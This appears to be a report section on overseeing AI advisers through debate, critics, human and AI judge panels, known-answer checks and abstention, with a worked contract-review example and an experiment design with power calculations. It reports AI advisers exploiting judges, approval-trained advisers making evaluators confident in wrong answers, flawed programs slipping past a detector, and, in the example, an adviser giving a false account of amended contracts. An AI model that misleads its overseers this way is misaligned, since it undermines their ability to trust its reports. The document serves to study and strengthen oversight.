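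Researchers disagree about whether developers need to train the critic along with the adviser. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) improved debaters by generating several responses and keeping the most successful. Improving the critic as well made no clear difference, though extra rounds reduced exploitation of the judge. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, an untrained critic did no better than having no critic. Picking the best of several responses can only find behaviour the model already shows occasionally, while long training can create new behaviour. The critic probably needs training too when the adviser is trained intensively, but the evidence for this is weak because the runs were preliminary.

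Extra rounds may matter most for weak judges. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from a rebuttal with their standard judge. But when they stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words, a rebuttal brought the solutions' accuracy nearly back to its level with the standard judge.

In an older study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also found that an AI judge became more accurate when the debaters had trained to win.

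### Cases with known answers

Some reviews should use questions whose answers the office already knows, and judges should learn those answers soon afterwards. In the puzzle experiments, judges learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they got feedback. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and court decisions, also reports that human accuracy was considerably poorer in studies without immediate feedback. Those studies may differ from the others in other ways, so the randomised puzzle experiment is better evidence.

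The overseer can also use known cases to estimate t and f herself, but she needs many cases. If judges accept 6 of 20 known false answers, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 50%. If they accept 30 of 100, the range narrows to 21% to 39%.

The false answers should be mistakes the adviser really makes. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that almost perfectly recognised programs from a model trained to plant flaws. It did little better than guessing on wrong programs from their own model, which was trained to win human approval. Judges who practise only on planted errors could have the same problem.

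### Several judges, and permission to abstain

Judges should decide separately before they confer, because in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, voting helped human judges but discussion didn't. When panels of identical AI judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven different AI judges improved from 58% to 64% after discussion, but those judges differed in both model and assigned personal background, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

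The value of each extra judge depends on how often judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts from the same AI model on one benchmark. At 0.7, nine judges are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Mixing models from different developers did not make their errors independent as long as they all received the same instructions. An overseer who wants variety should therefore also vary what judges see, for instance by giving one of them only the evidence and no argument.

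Finally, judges should be allowed to give no verdict. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61% of people who had read a debate were right. Accuracy was 74% among those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75% among those who reported at least 85. The stricter limit kept only about 28% of the judgements, roughly 60 people, so the 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. An office that can send only a quarter of its cases to expert review couldn't use the stricter limit, because it would refer nearly three quarters of them.

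The judge's confidence is also a poor way to screen answers if the adviser has learned to raise it. After the adviser was trained, evaluators were more often completely convinced by wrong answers to the passage questions. The overseer should use cases with known answers to set the confidence level required to accept an answer, and reset it whenever the adviser changes.

### One review from start to finish

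Suppose a city plans to renew 4,000 supplier contracts. An AI adviser has read them and reports that none lets the supplier raise prices without the city's consent. If a person needs ten minutes per contract, reading them all would take about 667 hours.

1. Three judges fix the claim. They agree that an automatic increase tied to inflation counts as a price rise and that a single counterexample is enough to reject the claim. Each privately writes down how likely the claim seems: 60%, 70% and 55%.
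2. The adviser gets 300 words. It reports that every contract follows one of six templates and quotes the price clause from each. Software confirms that the quotations are genuine.
3. A critic from another developer also gets 300 words and must name a contract and a clause. It points to a fuel surcharge in contract 812. A judge looks it up and finds that the next sentence requires the city's written approval. The objection fails, but the judges don't count this in the claim's favour, because the critic may have missed a better one.
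4. A colleague who won't vote sends the adviser a batch of written questions. One asks about contracts that somebody amended after signing. The adviser replies that the amendments changed only delivery dates. She has a list of 40 amended contracts from the finance office, which neither AI has seen.
5. She reads all 40 in just under seven hours. Two of them let the supplier raise prices after giving notice. She shows the judges both clauses, and they reject the claim.

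If those two contracts were the only exceptions, reading 40 contracts at random would have had only a 2% chance of finding at least one of them. The colleague found them mainly because of the list, since she could have read the amended contracts without asking anything. Her question led the adviser to make a definite false statement, which gives the judges a reason to doubt its other unsupported claims, whether it lied or made a mistake.

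If the 40 contracts had been clean, the judges would have turned to random checks. They can read 300 randomly chosen contracts in 50 hours, and if at least 1% of all contracts contradict the claim, they will find an exception about 95% of the time. Suppose they find none, and the office requires each judge to be at least 75% confident. If their separate verdicts have 90%, 85% and 60% confidence, they abstain on the claim that no contract allows such a rise, because the third judge falls short. They can still report that such contracts probably make up less than 1% of the total, and the city can decide whether that is good enough.

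Some of the office's reviews cover batches that staff have already read in full. Neither the judges nor the AIs can tell which ones, and the judges learn the result the next day.

### An experiment on the value of taking part

The main dispute is whether taking part in a live exchange helps a judge tell true answers from false ones or only makes her more willing to accept both. One experiment could largely settle this for a given kind of question. Every judge would see a question and a proposed answer, which would be true for half of the judges and false for the rest. The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to one of four groups.

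| Group | What the judge receives | What a comparison with the previous row measures |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | Only the question and the proposed answer | |
| Single message | A text written without any judge's questions, matched to the conversations in length and number of checkable claims | The effect of hearing arguments |
| Yoked transcript | Another judge's conversation, with the same time to decide | The effect of what the questions drew out |
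| Live exchange | Her own conversation with the adviser | The effect of taking part, including replies that fit her own doubts |

The main outcome is balanced accuracy, with t and f reported separately. The comparison between live judges and transcript readers shows whether the person who decides should also ask the questions. If the single message does as well as the transcript, live questions aren't worth their risks for that kind of case. The tutoring results suggest running the experiment on both material the judges can follow and material they can't, because the answer may differ.

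Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 65% to 75%. The usual formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.75,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.1875) / 0.01 ≈ 325,

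or 1,300 judgements for all four groups. Correcting for the three planned comparisons raises the number to about 435 per group. Detecting a rise of only five points, from 65% to 70%, would take about 1,370 per group even without that correction. By the same formula, the groups of 80 and 92 people who heard a consultant or read a debate in the experiment by Carro and colleagues were large enough to detect reliably only a difference of about 21 points between them.

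These numbers are correct only if every judgement is independent. Judges are expensive to recruit, so researchers usually ask each of them about several questions, but a judge who is gullible on one question tends to be gullible on the others. If each judge gives m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 471 judgements from 47 or 48 judges. With a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 910 judgements from 91 judges.

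Reusing questions causes a similar problem. Giving all four groups the same questions keeps differences in difficulty out of the comparison, but a conversation may help judges on one question and mislead them on another. Three hundred judgements about five questions would mostly show the effect of conversation on those five, so the researchers should use many questions and include the variation between them in the analysis.

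They should also repeat the experiment with an adviser trained on the approval of earlier judges. This would test whether the effect of live exchange with today's ordinary advisers holds once an adviser has adapted to the people who judge it.
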